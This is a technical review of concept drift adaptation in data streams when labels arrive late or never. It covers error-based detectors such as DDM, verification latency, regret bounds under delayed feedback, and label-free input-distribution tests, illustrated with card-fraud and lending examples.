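# Delayed and missing labels in drift adaptation: what remains of detect-and-retrain

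## How drift adaptation works and where it needs labels

A machine-learning model uses patterns learned from past cases to make predictions about new ones. When the world changes after training, those patterns may no longer hold, and the predictions get worse. Researchers call such a change concept drift, and the methods for detecting it and updating the model are called drift adaptation. Most of the work concerns data streams, where cases keep arriving one after another and the model must make a prediction for each as it comes. The usual method, detect-and-retrain, tracks the deployed model's error rate, raises an alarm when it rises, and trains a new model on recent data.

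To detect that a prediction was wrong, the system needs the label, which is the correct answer for that case. Sometimes the label arrives quickly. For example, a shop that forecasts tomorrow's food sales has the true figure tomorrow evening. In many other tasks labels are harder to get, because people use models to predict things they can't simply look up.

Card fraud is an everyday example. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how an industrial partner detects it. Fixed rules block the crudest attempts. A classifier then scores the payments that went through, and each day investigators phone the holders of the few riskiest cards and record whether the payment was genuine. The great majority of payments get no label until the cardholder notices a fraud and disputes it, or until enough time passes (a month, say) for the bank to count an undisputed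 payment as genuine. A typical payment made on 1 March is therefore scored that day but not labelled until April. A few of the default labels are wrong, because some cardholders never notice the fraud.

### Real drift and input drift

X is what the model can see of a case, and Y is the label. For a payment, X might be the amount, the merchant, the hour and the cardholder's recent spending. P(X) is then the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the relation between inputs and correct answers. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines concept drift between two moments as any difference in the joint distribution of X and Y. It calls a change in P(Y|X) real drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift. This report calls the latter input drift because earlier authors had used "virtual drift" in several incompatible senses.

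Their example is a reader who follows property news while looking for a flat. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant to this reader and articles on holiday homes are not. If a crisis produces more articles on houses, the mix of inputs changes but each article's correct label stays the same. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the same articles keep coming but their correct labels switch. This second change can't be detected from the articles alone. The bank faces both kinds of change too. In December people spend more and in different shops, though a given kind of payment may be no more suspicious than it was in November. When thieves switch to small supermarket purchases, payments of that kind are no longer safe.

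Input drift alone need not harm a classifier. Kuncheva's 2008 paper, *Classifier Ensembles for Detecting Concept Change in Streaming Data*, gives an example in which two equally common classes sit on either side of a dividing line and move directly apart. Every input has shifted, but the old line is still the best one. Kuncheva also describes a case that error monitoring misses, in which one class moves away from the line while the other stays where it was. The old model then makes slightly fewer mistakes than before, so no alarm goes off, even though a retrained model would make far fewer still. Kuncheva considers errors the strongest sign of harmful change that a system can have, but they show only that a model has got worse, not how much better a new one could be.

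Drift also occurs at different speeds. A factory may replace a sensor overnight, or the sensor may wear out over months. Old patterns may also return, as they do in fashion. A single odd case is noise and requires no adaptation. Much of the difficulty in designing a detector is telling random fluctuation from the start of a change.

### Predict, diagnose, update

Gama and colleagues reduce adaptive learning to a loop of three steps:

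1. **Predict.** A case X_t arrives and the current model L_t produces a prediction ŷ_t.
2. **Diagnose.** After some time the true label y_t arrives, and the system computes the loss f(ŷ_t, y_t), a number for how wrong the prediction was.
3. **Update.** The system may use the pair (X_t, y_t) to train the next model, L_{t+1}, or it may keep the model as it is.

The loop then repeats with the next case. The survey describes four modules around this loop: a memory that determines which past cases remain available, a learning algorithm, a running estimate of the loss, and a change detector.

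The change detector is optional. The survey uses the term "blind adaptation" for methods without one, such as retraining at regular intervals on a fixed number of recent cases or giving older cases less weight. Informed adaptation, which includes detect-and-retrain, waits for a trigger. Blind methods discount old data at the same rate whether or not anything has changed, so they adapt slowly after a sudden change and are wasteful when the data are stable. With a detector, the system can discard old data quickly after an alarm.

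Adapting without a detector still requires labels, because a window of recent payments can't be used for supervised training until someone has established which of them were frauds. Detect-and-retrain needs labels both for the detector, which decides when to retrain, and for the retraining itself. Kuncheva describes the same loop with explicit timing: the classifier predicts, the true label arrives, the detector receives both, and the system retrains if necessary, all before processing the next case.

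Researchers use labels a third time when they test these methods. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the data, which would let a model train on future cases, so stream researchers use prequential evaluation, also called test-then-train. Each case is used first to test the model and then to train it, so the model is never tested on a case it has already seen. The score is the accumulated loss, S = Σ f(ŷ_t, y_t), usually computed over a sliding window or with fading weights so that older results do not hide recent ones. Prequential evaluation also has the null-delay assumption built in. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) points out that the standard version treats each label as available as soon as the prediction is made. A method can therefore get a good published score by learning from labels that a working system would not yet have.

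### DDM, an error-based detector

An error-based detector monitors the model's mistakes. In *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed one of the simplest, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). It relies on a result from learning theory that a learner's error rate should fall as it sees more cases, as long as the distribution doesn't change. A significant rise in the error rate therefore suggests that the distribution has changed.

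Each labelled case counts as right or wrong, like a coin toss. After n of them the detector has an error rate p, with standard deviation

s = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The detector stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest so far. When p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min, the detector issues a warning and the system starts storing cases. When p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min, the detector raises an alarm and the system trains a new model on only the cases since the warning. If the error rate falls back before the second threshold is reached, the warning counts as a false alarm and the system keeps the old model. The two thresholds correspond to roughly 95% and 99% confidence under a normal approximation, which needs more than 30 cases.

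A model that has been wrong on 100 of its first 1,000 labelled cases, at a steady error rate, has p = 0.10 and s = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. Because s shrinks as n grows, the latest value of p + s is also the lowest, so these values are p_min and s_min. The warning comes when p + s reaches about 0.119 and the alarm at about 0.1285.

If real drift then raises the error rate on new cases from 10% to 30%, the running rate p climbs slowly because it also averages over a thousand older cases. If errors arrive exactly at the new rate, the warning comes about 50 cases after the change and the alarm a little over 100 cases after it. The new model starts with about 55 training cases. If the stable period had lasted 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, the alarm would have come around 300 cases after the same jump.

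Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM with three kinds of learner on eight artificial datasets with known change points. It reduced errors substantially for neural networks and decision trees on most of the datasets, but little or not at all for a perceptron, a simple linear model. On one dataset, a neural network's final error rate was 35.1% without detection and 0.2% with it. On price data from an Australian electricity market, a decision tree with DDM had an error rate of 10.4% on the final day, against 18.7% for a tree trained on all the history. The researchers also tried well over a hundred starting points for the training data, checking each against the true labels, and the best gave the same 10.4%. DDM detected no drift in census data from a single moment, where none should occur.

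In all of these tests, the learner got feedback immediately after each decision. This suits the electricity task because the label records whether the price is above or below a recent average, which is known once the price is set. Gama, Medas and colleagues criticized an earlier detector for requiring users to report the true class, since only part of this feedback is available in some applications. DDM also requires the true class.

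The quantities n, p and s are calculated from labelled cases only. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) makes this point about DDM and two other well-known detectors, whose statistics describe only the verified part of the stream. Suppose the bank's thieves change their methods on 1 March and labels take five weeks. The hundred-odd cases that would set off the alarm arrive within minutes, but the detector has no record of their errors until April, so its reading stays at a normal 10% until then. *DT-GOL* (2026), a proposal for learning with late labels, calls the period between a change and the first labels for cases after it the "blind adaptation zone".

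Investigators' same-day labels are of limited help because they cover only the payments that the classifier ranked as most suspicious. An error rate computed from them is roughly the rate of false alerts, and it would barely change if a new kind of fraud appeared that the classifier scored as harmless.

### Verification latency

The delay has had several names. According to Krempl and Spiliopoulou's *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams* (2013), a writer on credit scoring called it "time lag" in 2004, and Kuncheva called it "label delay" in 2008, giving the example of a bank loan whose outcome becomes known two years after the decision. The name that lasted, "verification latency", comes from Marrs, Hickey and Black's *The Impact of Latency on Online Classification Learning with Concept Drift* (2010). Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for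 Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), define it as T(y) − T(x), where T(x) is when a case becomes available and T(y) is when its label does.

Label latency is null when the label arrives immediately, intermediate when it arrives after a finite delay, and extreme when no more labels arrive after an initial labelled set. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) uses the terms immediate, delayed and infinite for the same three categories. Gomes and colleagues note that under extreme latency, nobody can confidently check the model's accuracy while it runs.

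Label latency depends partly on what counts as the correct answer. Marrs and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system. If the system is meant to reproduce a medical expert's judgement, the expert's verdict is the label and the latency is zero, even if the expert later turns out to have been wrong. If it is meant to identify the patient's disease, the label is available only once the true diagnosis is known.

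Late labels and missing labels are separate problems, and a stream can have either or both. Gomes and colleagues accordingly distinguish four settings, here with an example of each:

| | Every case gets a label | Some cases never get one |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels come immediately** | Next-day food sales | Spam filtering, where users correct some messages on the spot |
| **Labels come late** | Default within a year on loans already granted | Card payments |

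Prequential evaluation and DDM assume the conditions in the top left cell. In the bottom left cell, the delay can vary from case to case but has a finite maximum. Research on learning from a mix of labelled and unlabelled cases had mostly dealt with the top right cell, and in 2021 Gomes and colleagues judged that the bottom right had not yet been studied thoroughly.

Card payments belong in the bottom right because the bank blocks some of them. Marrs and colleagues note that a blocked transaction never gets a verified label, and they treat its label latency as infinite. Blocking a payment on the model's prediction removes the evidence of whether that prediction was correct. Such labels are censored, as are those of refused loan applicants, who never get the chance to default.

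The delay can also depend on the label itself. A borrower may default in the third month, but no one can record a loan as repaid until its term ends, so among recent loans the bad ones get their labels first. Software defect prediction has the same asymmetry, with longer delays. Cabral, Minku and colleagues, in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (2019), studied models that predict, when a programmer submits a code change, whether it introduces a defect. Across ten open-source projects, defects took from one day to 4,210 days (over eleven years) to come to light. Project medians ranged from 15 to 416.5 days.

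No event confirms that a change is free of defects, so someone has to decide how long to wait before labeling it clean. Cabral and colleagues chose 90 days and corrected the label if a defect surfaced later. A longer wait would make the labels more accurate, but the labeled code would be older and less like the current code. In two of the ten projects, the median delay in finding a defect was about 200 days or more, so over half of the defective changes there first entered the training data as clean.

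Marrs and colleagues simulated how such delays affect a learner after drift. They used artificial data whose rules changed abruptly and a decision-tree learner that retrained every 500 time steps and tried to purge outdated cases. Without latency, accuracy fell sharply at the change and recovered immediately. With a constant latency of 2,000 steps, accuracy stayed at its low point for 2,000 steps and then recovered. With random latencies that had the same average, most of them short and a few very long, recovery began sooner but then proceeded slowly. When the rules changed twice, accuracy settled at 54%, although the best possible was 77.9%.

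The cause was contamination by cases from earlier rules. In the first batch of labels after the second change, 12% of the cases came from the rules then in force, 72% from the previous rules and 16% from the ones before those, so the learner was fitting a mixture of all three. The result comes from a single learner on synthetic data with sudden changes. That learner treated all newly arrived cases as current, though Marrs and colleagues argue that a case should carry the date of its prediction. A learner that used those dates might well have done better. Still, the two experiments had the same average delay and very different outcomes, which suggests that a single number of days can't adequately summarize the problem.

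### What the 2013 survey assumed

Card fraud violates all the assumptions about labels that Krempl and Spiliopoulou listed as common in stream mining: labels are correct and complete, they arrive before the next case, they cost nothing, and the classifier doesn't affect which cases get one.

The survey by Gama and colleagues mainly covers real drift, which may not show in the inputs, and states that techniques for handling it typically rely on feedback about predictive performance. It sets aside drift that can be detected from the inputs alone. It states that the methods it reviews "rely on immediate arrival of feedback", but notes that real feedback may be late, unreliable, biased or costly, and gives credit scoring, with its typical one-year horizon, as an example. One of its applications, the flow of fuel in an industrial boiler, has no true labels, only estimates that engineers reconstruct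 afterwards from the records. The survey concludes that research on validating detection and adaptation under late labels had barely started, and it lists reducing the dependence on timely and accurate labels among the next challenges.

The assumption is still widely used more than a decade later. *When Does Oversampling Help?* reviews the main families of drift-adaptive learners, from ensembles to explicit detectors, and finds that they are designed for labels that arrive in step with the predictions.

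After describing the three-step loop in their survey, Gama and colleagues acknowledge that labels may "come with a delay" or be "not available at all", and that new cases may need predictions before the labels for earlier ones arrive. In that case, they write, the update would come later, "but the principles of operation remain the same."

That sentence covers two different situations. If a label is late, the system can still predict, diagnose and update in the same order, so "delayed" is a fair description, at least when every label is late by the same amount. If the label never comes, there is no loss to compute and no new pair to train on, so the loop stops after prediction. Most of the cases above fall between these two. Some labels arrive in a day and others in a year, and the model's own decisions help determine which ones arrive at all. Do the principles of operation remain the same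 in these cases?

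## The view that late labels only slow adaptation down

On the simplest view, late labels only slow adaptation down. The system keeps the detect-and-retrain loop, feeds it each label on arrival, and adapts later than it would have with prompt labels.

Suppose drift raises a model's error rate from 10% to 30%, and labels arrive 10,000 cases late. By the time the first label from after the drift arrives, the model has made about 0.20 × 10,000 = 2,000 extra mistakes. A detector such as DDM then needs a hundred to a few hundred labelled cases before it signals drift, which adds another 20 to 60 mistakes. Almost all of the extra mistakes come from the label delay, so a better error-based detector could prevent only a small share of them.

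Those 2,000 mistakes recur with every change, so their effect on the average error rate depends on how often changes come. With one change every million cases, the delay raises the average error rate by 0.2 percentage points, which many users would never notice. With one every 20,000 cases, the model is out of date half the time and its average error rate doubles to 20%. Once changes come every 10,000 cases or faster, each label describes rules that no longer hold by the time it arrives. In general, the extra error is roughly the jump in the error rate times d/L, where d is the delay and L is the gap between changes, so the view amounts to a claim that d/L is small. This formula assumes that d is smaller than L and that retraining quickly restores the old accuracy.

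### Delay and regret

The theory of online learning measures the effect of delay through regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single strategy in hindsight. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay adds to the regret bound in stochastic problems, where outcomes are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Delay multiplies the bound in adversarial problems, where it must hold for the worst possible sequence of outcomes.

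The stochastic result rests on the fact that order doesn't matter when all outcomes come from the same distribution. One result of a given choice is as informative as any other. The algorithm therefore keeps a queue of late results for each choice and runs an ordinary no-delay learner on the queues. If the learner needs a result and the queue is empty, the algorithm repeats that choice in the real world until one arrives. The inner learner never experiences a delay, and the expected regret satisfies

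E[R_n] ≤ E[R_n without delay] + Σ_i Δ_i · E[G*_i],

where Δ_i is how much worse choice i is on average than the best choice, and G*_i is the largest number of results for choice i that are outstanding at any one time. If delays have a maximum, the added term stays the same size however long the stream runs. The learner pays once for the delay and then carries on as before.

For adversarial problems Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the no-delay learner. Each copy makes a prediction and then sits idle until its own label arrives. A fixed delay of d cases takes d + 1 copies, and each of them sees only one case in d + 1. If the regret of a single learner grows like √n, the total is

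(d + 1) · √(n/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)n).

A delay of 99 cases multiplies regret by 10, and a delay of 10,000 multiplies it by about 100. Weinberger and Ordentlich proved in 2002 that, for a fixed delay and a learner that sees the full outcome, no method does better in the worst case than splitting the stream like this. *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019) gives the same rate. In the worst case, the sequence changes once every d + 1 steps, so the first label from each new phase arrives just as the phase ends. In the terms used above, d/L is about 1.

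The results are slightly more favorable for bandit problems, where the learner sees only the outcome of its own choice. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best adversarial rate as √(TK) + √D, for T rounds, K choices and a total delay of D. Delay adds to regret here too, but the √D term keeps growing with the length of the stream.

The most reassuring bound is for stochastic problems, which in this sense have no drift and so require no adaptation. The adversarial bound allows any amount of change but compares the learner with one fixed strategy, which may do badly when conditions change. A better measure is dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a sequence of strategies that can move over time. The total distance that the sequence moves is its path length, P_T. Without delay, the best possible rate for convex losses is √(T(1 +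 P_T)), as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions*.

Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, added delay to this setting. Their basic algorithm takes one training step for each piece of late feedback in the order of arrival, which is about as close to simply waiting as an algorithm can get. A refined version runs several copies with different learning rates and tracks whichever has done best on the feedback so far. Its dynamic regret is of order √(dT(1 + P_T)), where d is the average delay under mild assumptions and the maximum delay in the worst case. Dividing by T gives an average regret per case of order

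√(d(1 + P_T)/T),

which is small only if the delay times the amount of change is small compared with the length of the stream. That is the d/L condition again, this time with a proof behind it.

The proof covers convex losses, so it applies to logistic regression but not to neural networks. It also offers only limited support for detect-and-retrain, because the basic algorithm has no drift detector and keeps learning from whatever arrives.

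The bounds of Joulani and colleagues also depend on assumptions about where delays come from. The additive bound requires delays to be independent of outcomes, which is not true of loans because defaults become known before repayments do. The multiplicative bound requires delays to be independent of the learner's predictions, which is not true when a bank blocks payments its model flags as suspicious. *Handling Delayed Labels in Temporally Evolving Data Streams* (Plasse and Adams, 2016) classifies delays by mechanism as well as magnitude, and shows how to use delayed labels to update a classifier in advance. According to *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification* (Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, 2020), Plasse and Adams proposed no procedure for evaluating such a system.

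### Should the system use the unlabelled cases while it waits?

When labels arrive late, a system always has some recent cases without them. Kuncheva and Sánchez (2008), in *Nearest Neighbour Classifiers for Streaming Data with Delayed Labelling*, asked whether a classifier should learn from these cases immediately or wait for their labels. A classifier that learns immediately may train on its own wrong predictions, while waiting may cause it to fall behind the drift.

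They tested two classifiers that store past cases and give each new case the label of its nearest stored neighbour. IB2 stores every case it gets wrong. IB3 does the same but also discards stored cases with a poor record. For each unlabelled case, the system compared the labels of its two nearest neighbours. If the labels agreed, the system took the prediction to be correct. If they disagreed, it stored the case under the nearest neighbour's label and corrected that label when the true one arrived.

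The comparison covered 28 datasets and ten delays, from zero to infinity. For IB2, using the unlabelled cases was significantly better than waiting for labels in 113 of the 280 comparisons and significantly worse in 76. For IB3, the same strategy performed very badly. Kuncheva and Sánchez found no clear evidence either way on whether using unlabelled cases is generally better than waiting. They had shuffled the data, so it contained no drift, and they expected waiting to do worse on data that did.

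Sixteen years later, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment with drift and on a much larger scale in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*. They used about 25,000 GPU hours on four image streams: photographs to place on a map, landmarks, satellite pictures, and a century of American high-school yearbook portraits. At each time step, the model classifies a new batch of 64 or 128 images and then receives the labels for the batch from d steps earlier. The baseline ignores unlabelled images and trains on the newest labelled batch together with a random batch of older labelled images kept in memory.

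They compare this baseline with twelve methods from three families. Self-supervised methods learn from images through tasks that need no labels. Pseudo-labelling, a semi-supervised method, trains on the model's own predictions. Test-time adaptation adjusts a copy of the model to the newest images just before it predicts. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with the best of the three families in the last column.

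| Stream | Baseline, no delay | Baseline, 10 steps | Baseline, 50 steps | Baseline, 100 steps | Best of the three families, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo location | 20.3 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| Landmarks | 24.1 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 12.7 |
| Satellite images | 63.0 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Yearbook | 97.0 | 92.0 | 76.5 | 63.0 | 66.8 |

On the first three streams, no method in these families beat plain training on late labels. Csaba and colleagues state this result for all twelve methods without exception, but on the yearbook stream all three families did slightly better than plain training at the longest delay. The gain of up to 3.8 points is small next to the 34 points lost to the delay.

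This is good evidence for the simple view, with one qualification. Every method was allowed the same amount of computing, and a self-supervised or pseudo-labelling step takes twice as much as an ordinary one, so the baseline could make two updates on true labels for every update the other methods made. The result shows that when computing is scarce, it is better to use it on true labels, even old ones, but a bank with a small model and plenty of computing power doesn't have to make that choice.

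The table also shows that the effect of delay varies by stream. On the landmark stream, most of the loss in accuracy comes from the first ten steps of delay. On the yearbook stream, the loss keeps growing with longer delays because men's appearance changed in the 1970s. The accuracy of the model without delay dipped and soon recovered, while that of the delayed models fell further and recovered later. The whole stream lasts only a little over 200 steps, so a delay of 100 covers nearly half of it.

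### Choosing which old labels to train on

Csaba and colleagues' importance-weighted memory sampling did beat the baseline, and it also trains only on true labels. The model predicts a class for each new image. The system then searches its memory for labelled images whose true class matches that prediction, and compares their internal features with those of the new image. It draws a training batch from these matches, favouring the most similar, and uses it in place of the newest labelled batch. The comparison adds less than 1% to the computation needed to make predictions.

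On landmarks, this recovered all of the accuracy lost to a 10-step delay and 87% of the loss at 100 steps. On photo location it recovered 33% and 16%, and on the yearbook stream almost nothing. In a further test on landmarks with a 10-step delay, the baseline scored 14.8%. Replacing the newest labelled batch with a random one from memory raised this to 18.4%, and choosing the replacement by similarity raised it to 23.3%. Part of the gain therefore came from not training on the newest labels, which had made the model overfit to out-of-date data.

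The method suits landmarks because the correct label for a photograph of a given tower doesn't change. But if thieves switch to small supermarket purchases, the most similar payments in the bank's memory are honest ones, and training on them would reinforce the model's mistake of treating these thefts as honest payments.

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Region Enhanced Online Learning Method for Intermediate Verification Latency*, try to sort out which old labels still hold. Drift often affects only some kinds of case, and labels from the other kinds stay good however late they are. Their framework, DUST, takes the neighbourhood of a case and compares the average position of older inputs there, c_A, with that of recent ones, c_B. The drift index is

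Δ = (n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)) · (c_A − c_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c_A − c_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of older and recent inputs and Σ is their covariance. If nothing has moved, Δ follows a chi-square distribution, and a value below the critical threshold χ² marks the neighbourhood as stable.

DUST uses this in two ways. When a late label arrives for a case in a stable neighbourhood, the model trains on it twice instead of the usual once. For a new case without a label, DUST takes a vote among nearby older labels and trains on the winner if its share of the vote reaches C^(Δ/χ² − 1), where C is the number of classes. With two classes, a bare majority is enough when Δ is zero. The winner needs 71% of the vote when Δ is half the threshold χ², and all of it when Δ reaches the threshold.

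On 22 synthetic and 11 real streams with labels 1,000 cases late, DUST beat simply waiting for the labels by 0.4 to 2.3 points on average, depending on the base learner and the type of stream. With Zhong and colleagues' standard learner, accuracy on the real streams rose from 62.0% to 63.2%. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when they removed the voting step, so the extra pass over old labels contributed little. When they increased the average delay from 50 to 2,000 cases, all the methods tended to get worse, and on two of the real streams several of them, including DUST, lost nearly 20 points.

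A problem with the index itself is that it uses only inputs. It would classify the reader who buys a house and starts planning a holiday as perfectly stable, and DUST would train twice on each outdated label. One of the tests by Zhong and colleagues has this form. Inputs are uniform throughout, and only the threshold on the sum of two features changes, from 7 to 9. This switches the label of 16% of cases, so classifying every case as stable would be right 84% of the time. Of the cases that the index classified as stable, only about 80% were.

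*Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) instead uses labels to find the drifted regions. It adds the time of each case as an extra feature and trains an ordinary decision tree. The tree can split on time in regions where the old and new labels disagree, and the model discards the old cases only in those regions. This would detect the change in the house-buyer example, but only after the new labels arrive.

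### Revising a prediction before its label arrives

The loop scores a model on the prediction it makes when a case arrives. Grzenda and colleagues note that the model keeps learning from other labels while a case waits for its own, so the system can predict the same case again, as bus-stop displays do continually. Their method divides each waiting period into 100 equal parts, measures accuracy in each, and takes a weighted average. The parameter α is the ratio of the first prediction's weight to that of the last one before the label. For bus arrivals, every prediction matters equally, so α = 1 is reasonable. For bankruptcy, an early warning is much more useful than a late one, so α should be higher.

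Late labels do less harm when predictions can be revised before the labels arrive. On a forest-cover dataset with labels 1,000 cases late, an adaptive random forest's first predictions were right 51.1% of the time, and its last predictions before the labels arrived were right 80.9% of the time. Revision can also change which model to choose, since in five of the six streams the method with the best first predictions did not have the best last predictions. Revised predictions are less useful to a lender who has already paid out a loan than to a bus passenger who can still change plans.

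Grzenda and colleagues tested a rule that learns nothing and repeats the last label it has seen. When predicting electricity prices a day ahead, it scored 49.8% on first predictions and 85.4% on last ones, well ahead of every real learner. Rising prices tend to keep rising, so the previous label helps predict the next. In all experiments on delay, a method that loses prompt labels also loses this shortcut, so the drop in its score overstates how much more slowly it adapts to drift.

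This probably explains some of the gap that Zhong and colleagues report. On their real streams, which include the electricity and forest-cover data, accuracy with no delay was 78.9%, almost 17 points higher than with plain waiting. On the synthetic streams, the gap was only 3.4 points. Csaba and colleagues mention a similar effect in image streams, where pictures of the same category tend to arrive in bursts.

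### When drift is faster than labelling

Hu and Kantardzic (2017), in *Sliding Reservoir Approach for Delayed Labeling in Streaming Data Classification*, call the simple view "wait-and-train" and object that if changes come faster than labels, its models "may be permanently outdated". The arithmetic of d/L and the worst case in the regret bounds both support this objection.

In their own test on synthetic data, they compared wait-and-train with a model that never updates and one that gets its labels at once. When labels arrived 6 chunks late (a chunk is 300 cases), wait-and-train kept about 65% of the benefit of immediate retraining. It kept 28% at 12 chunks and only 9% at 18.

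The alternative system trains a new model as soon as a label-free detector signals a change, using stored older labels and current unlabelled cases. At 18 chunks, this kept 27% of the benefit if the requested labels all arrived together and 45% if they trickled in. At 6 chunks, wait-and-train did better under both arrival patterns. The comparison is a little unfair to wait-and-train, which used no labels until the full set had arrived. A learner that trained on each label as it came would still fit the simple view and might have closed some of the gap.

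Being permanently out of date also does less harm when each change invalidates only part of what the model has learned. In the synthetic streams of Zhong and colleagues, a single abrupt or gradual change altered between 4.6% and 87.5% of the labels. A model that is always one change behind is barely less accurate at the low end of that range but nearly useless at the high end.

The spam data that Hu and Kantardzic used look more like the mild case. Their detector found 11 possible changes in 9,324 emails, or about one every four chunks of 200, so even the shortest delay of 6 chunks was longer than the typical gap. Yet wait-and-train still scored well above the static model, which never updated, and tripling the delay lowered its score by only about 10%. However, the detector monitored only inputs, so some of those changes may not have affected what counted as spam. The static model's published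 score is also too low to fit its reported accuracy of around 50%, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The view that late labels only slow adaptation down is harder to defend when some labels never arrive. In the adversarial algorithm of Joulani and colleagues, a copy of the learner whose label never arrives stays idle forever, and the system has to create another to replace it. If 10% of labels never arrive, about 0.1n copies are permanently idle after n cases. Substituting that number for the delay gives a regret bound of about √(0.1n · n), or 0.32n. This bound grows in proportion to n, so it no longer guarantees that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero.

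## The view that inputs and model outputs can be watched instead

When labels are late or missing, a deployed model still receives inputs and makes a prediction for each. Label-free detectors monitor these inputs and predictions instead of the model's errors. Inputs are available immediately, need no extra collection, and often shift in distribution when conditions change. If thieves switch to small supermarket purchases, more of those purchases may appear in the bank's data the same day, weeks before the first labels arrive.

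Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, argue for this view on grounds of cost. They imagine a classifier that detects hate speech among the 500 million tweets posted each day. Labelling just 0.5% of them, at a dollar for every 50, would cost $50,000 a day and keep 350 people busy. As long as the model is stable, those labels only confirm that it still works. Sethi and Kantardzic accept that retraining needs labels, so they propose to save only the labels that detect-and-retrain uses for detection.

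Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* that drift is observable without labels only if the inputs change.

### Testing each feature

The simplest detector stores a reference window of old inputs, often from the model's training data, and compares it with a window of recent inputs, one feature at a time. The usual comparison is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each value x, it takes the share of old cases at or below x, F_old(x), and the same share of recent cases, F_new(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

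D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

With n cases in each window, the test signals a change if D exceeds about c·√(2/n). The constant c is 1.36 if the user accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, and 1.95 for a rate of 0.1%. If 30% of the bank's payments used to be under $20 and now 42% are, D is at least 0.12. With 1,000 payments in each window, the threshold at the 5% level is 0.061, so the detector raises an alarm.

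Testing many features produces frequent false alarms. If the bank tests 50 features every day at the 5% level and nothing changes, it should expect 2.5 false alarms a day. If the features are independent, at least one will occur on 92% of days. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. At the resulting 0.1% per feature, false alarms occur on about 5% of days, or 18 days a year. To expect only one a year, the bank has to set the level at 1/(50 × 365), or about 0.0055% per test. This makes the test moderately less sensitive. With windows of 1,000 payments, the gap needed for an alarm rises from 6.1 percentage points at the 5% level to 10.2.

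The correction does not prevent alarms about changes that are real but harmless. With 100,000 payments in each window, a gap of about 1 percentage point triggers an alarm even at the strictest of these levels, and the difference between a Tuesday and a Saturday is probably larger. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) adds that these tests treat all features as equally important, so a change in a feature the classifier hardly uses counts as much as a change in the most informative one.

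*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) included a detector of this kind in a comparison on 19 streams. It tested every feature at the 0.1% level against a fixed reference window and raised an alarm if any had changed. After each alarm, labels were requested for the latest 500 or 1,000 cases and the model was retrained. On 13 of the 19 streams, the detector requested more than 90% of all labels, so using it was little different from retraining at regular intervals.

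### Testing all features at once

A single test on all the features together avoids part of the multiple-testing problem. The image-based detector IBDD, by Souza and colleagues, takes this approach. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes it as turning each window of data into a two-dimensional image and measuring how much pixel brightness differs between two windows' images. In tests on streams such as heartbeats and flying insects, IBDD was faster and more accurate than the window tests it was compared with.

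*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, instead reduces the comparison to one t-test. The method stores the training data and a reference set from the same period. When a new set of cases arrives, it splits all three sets into n batches of k cases. It then computes the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch. If nothing has changed, the two distances should be equal on average, so the method runs a paired t-test on the n differences and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 5%. That threshold directly sets the false alarm rate, regardless of the number of features, but daily use would still require a correction for the number of days.

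The batches save computation because the time needed to compute these distances grows with the square or cube of the sample size, so a hundred small comparisons take much less time than one large one. Users can choose the distance. Tan and colleagues tried earth mover's distance, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They simulated 100 independent, normally distributed features and then slightly shifted all the means, all the variances or all the correlations. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which each method raised a false alarm (first row) or missed the drift (other rows).

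| Simulated change | Kolmogorov-Smirnov with Bonferroni | Batched earth mover's | Batched MMD | Batched KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Means up by 0.03 standard deviations | 0 | 91 | 25 | 98 |
| Variances up by 1% | 95 | 16 | 96 | 16 |
| Correlations up from 0 to 0.07 | 98 | 90 | 3 | 0 |

All the methods kept false alarms near 5%, but none of them detected all three kinds of change. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks one feature at a time, so it can't detect a change in correlations that leaves each feature looking the same on its own. It detected every shift in the means, partly because it used more cases. Tan and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computing, and because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs less computing per case, it could use 87,900 new cases while the batched methods used only 5,000 or 10,000. In a later experiment with 5,000 cases, it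 missed 13% of the same shifts in the means.

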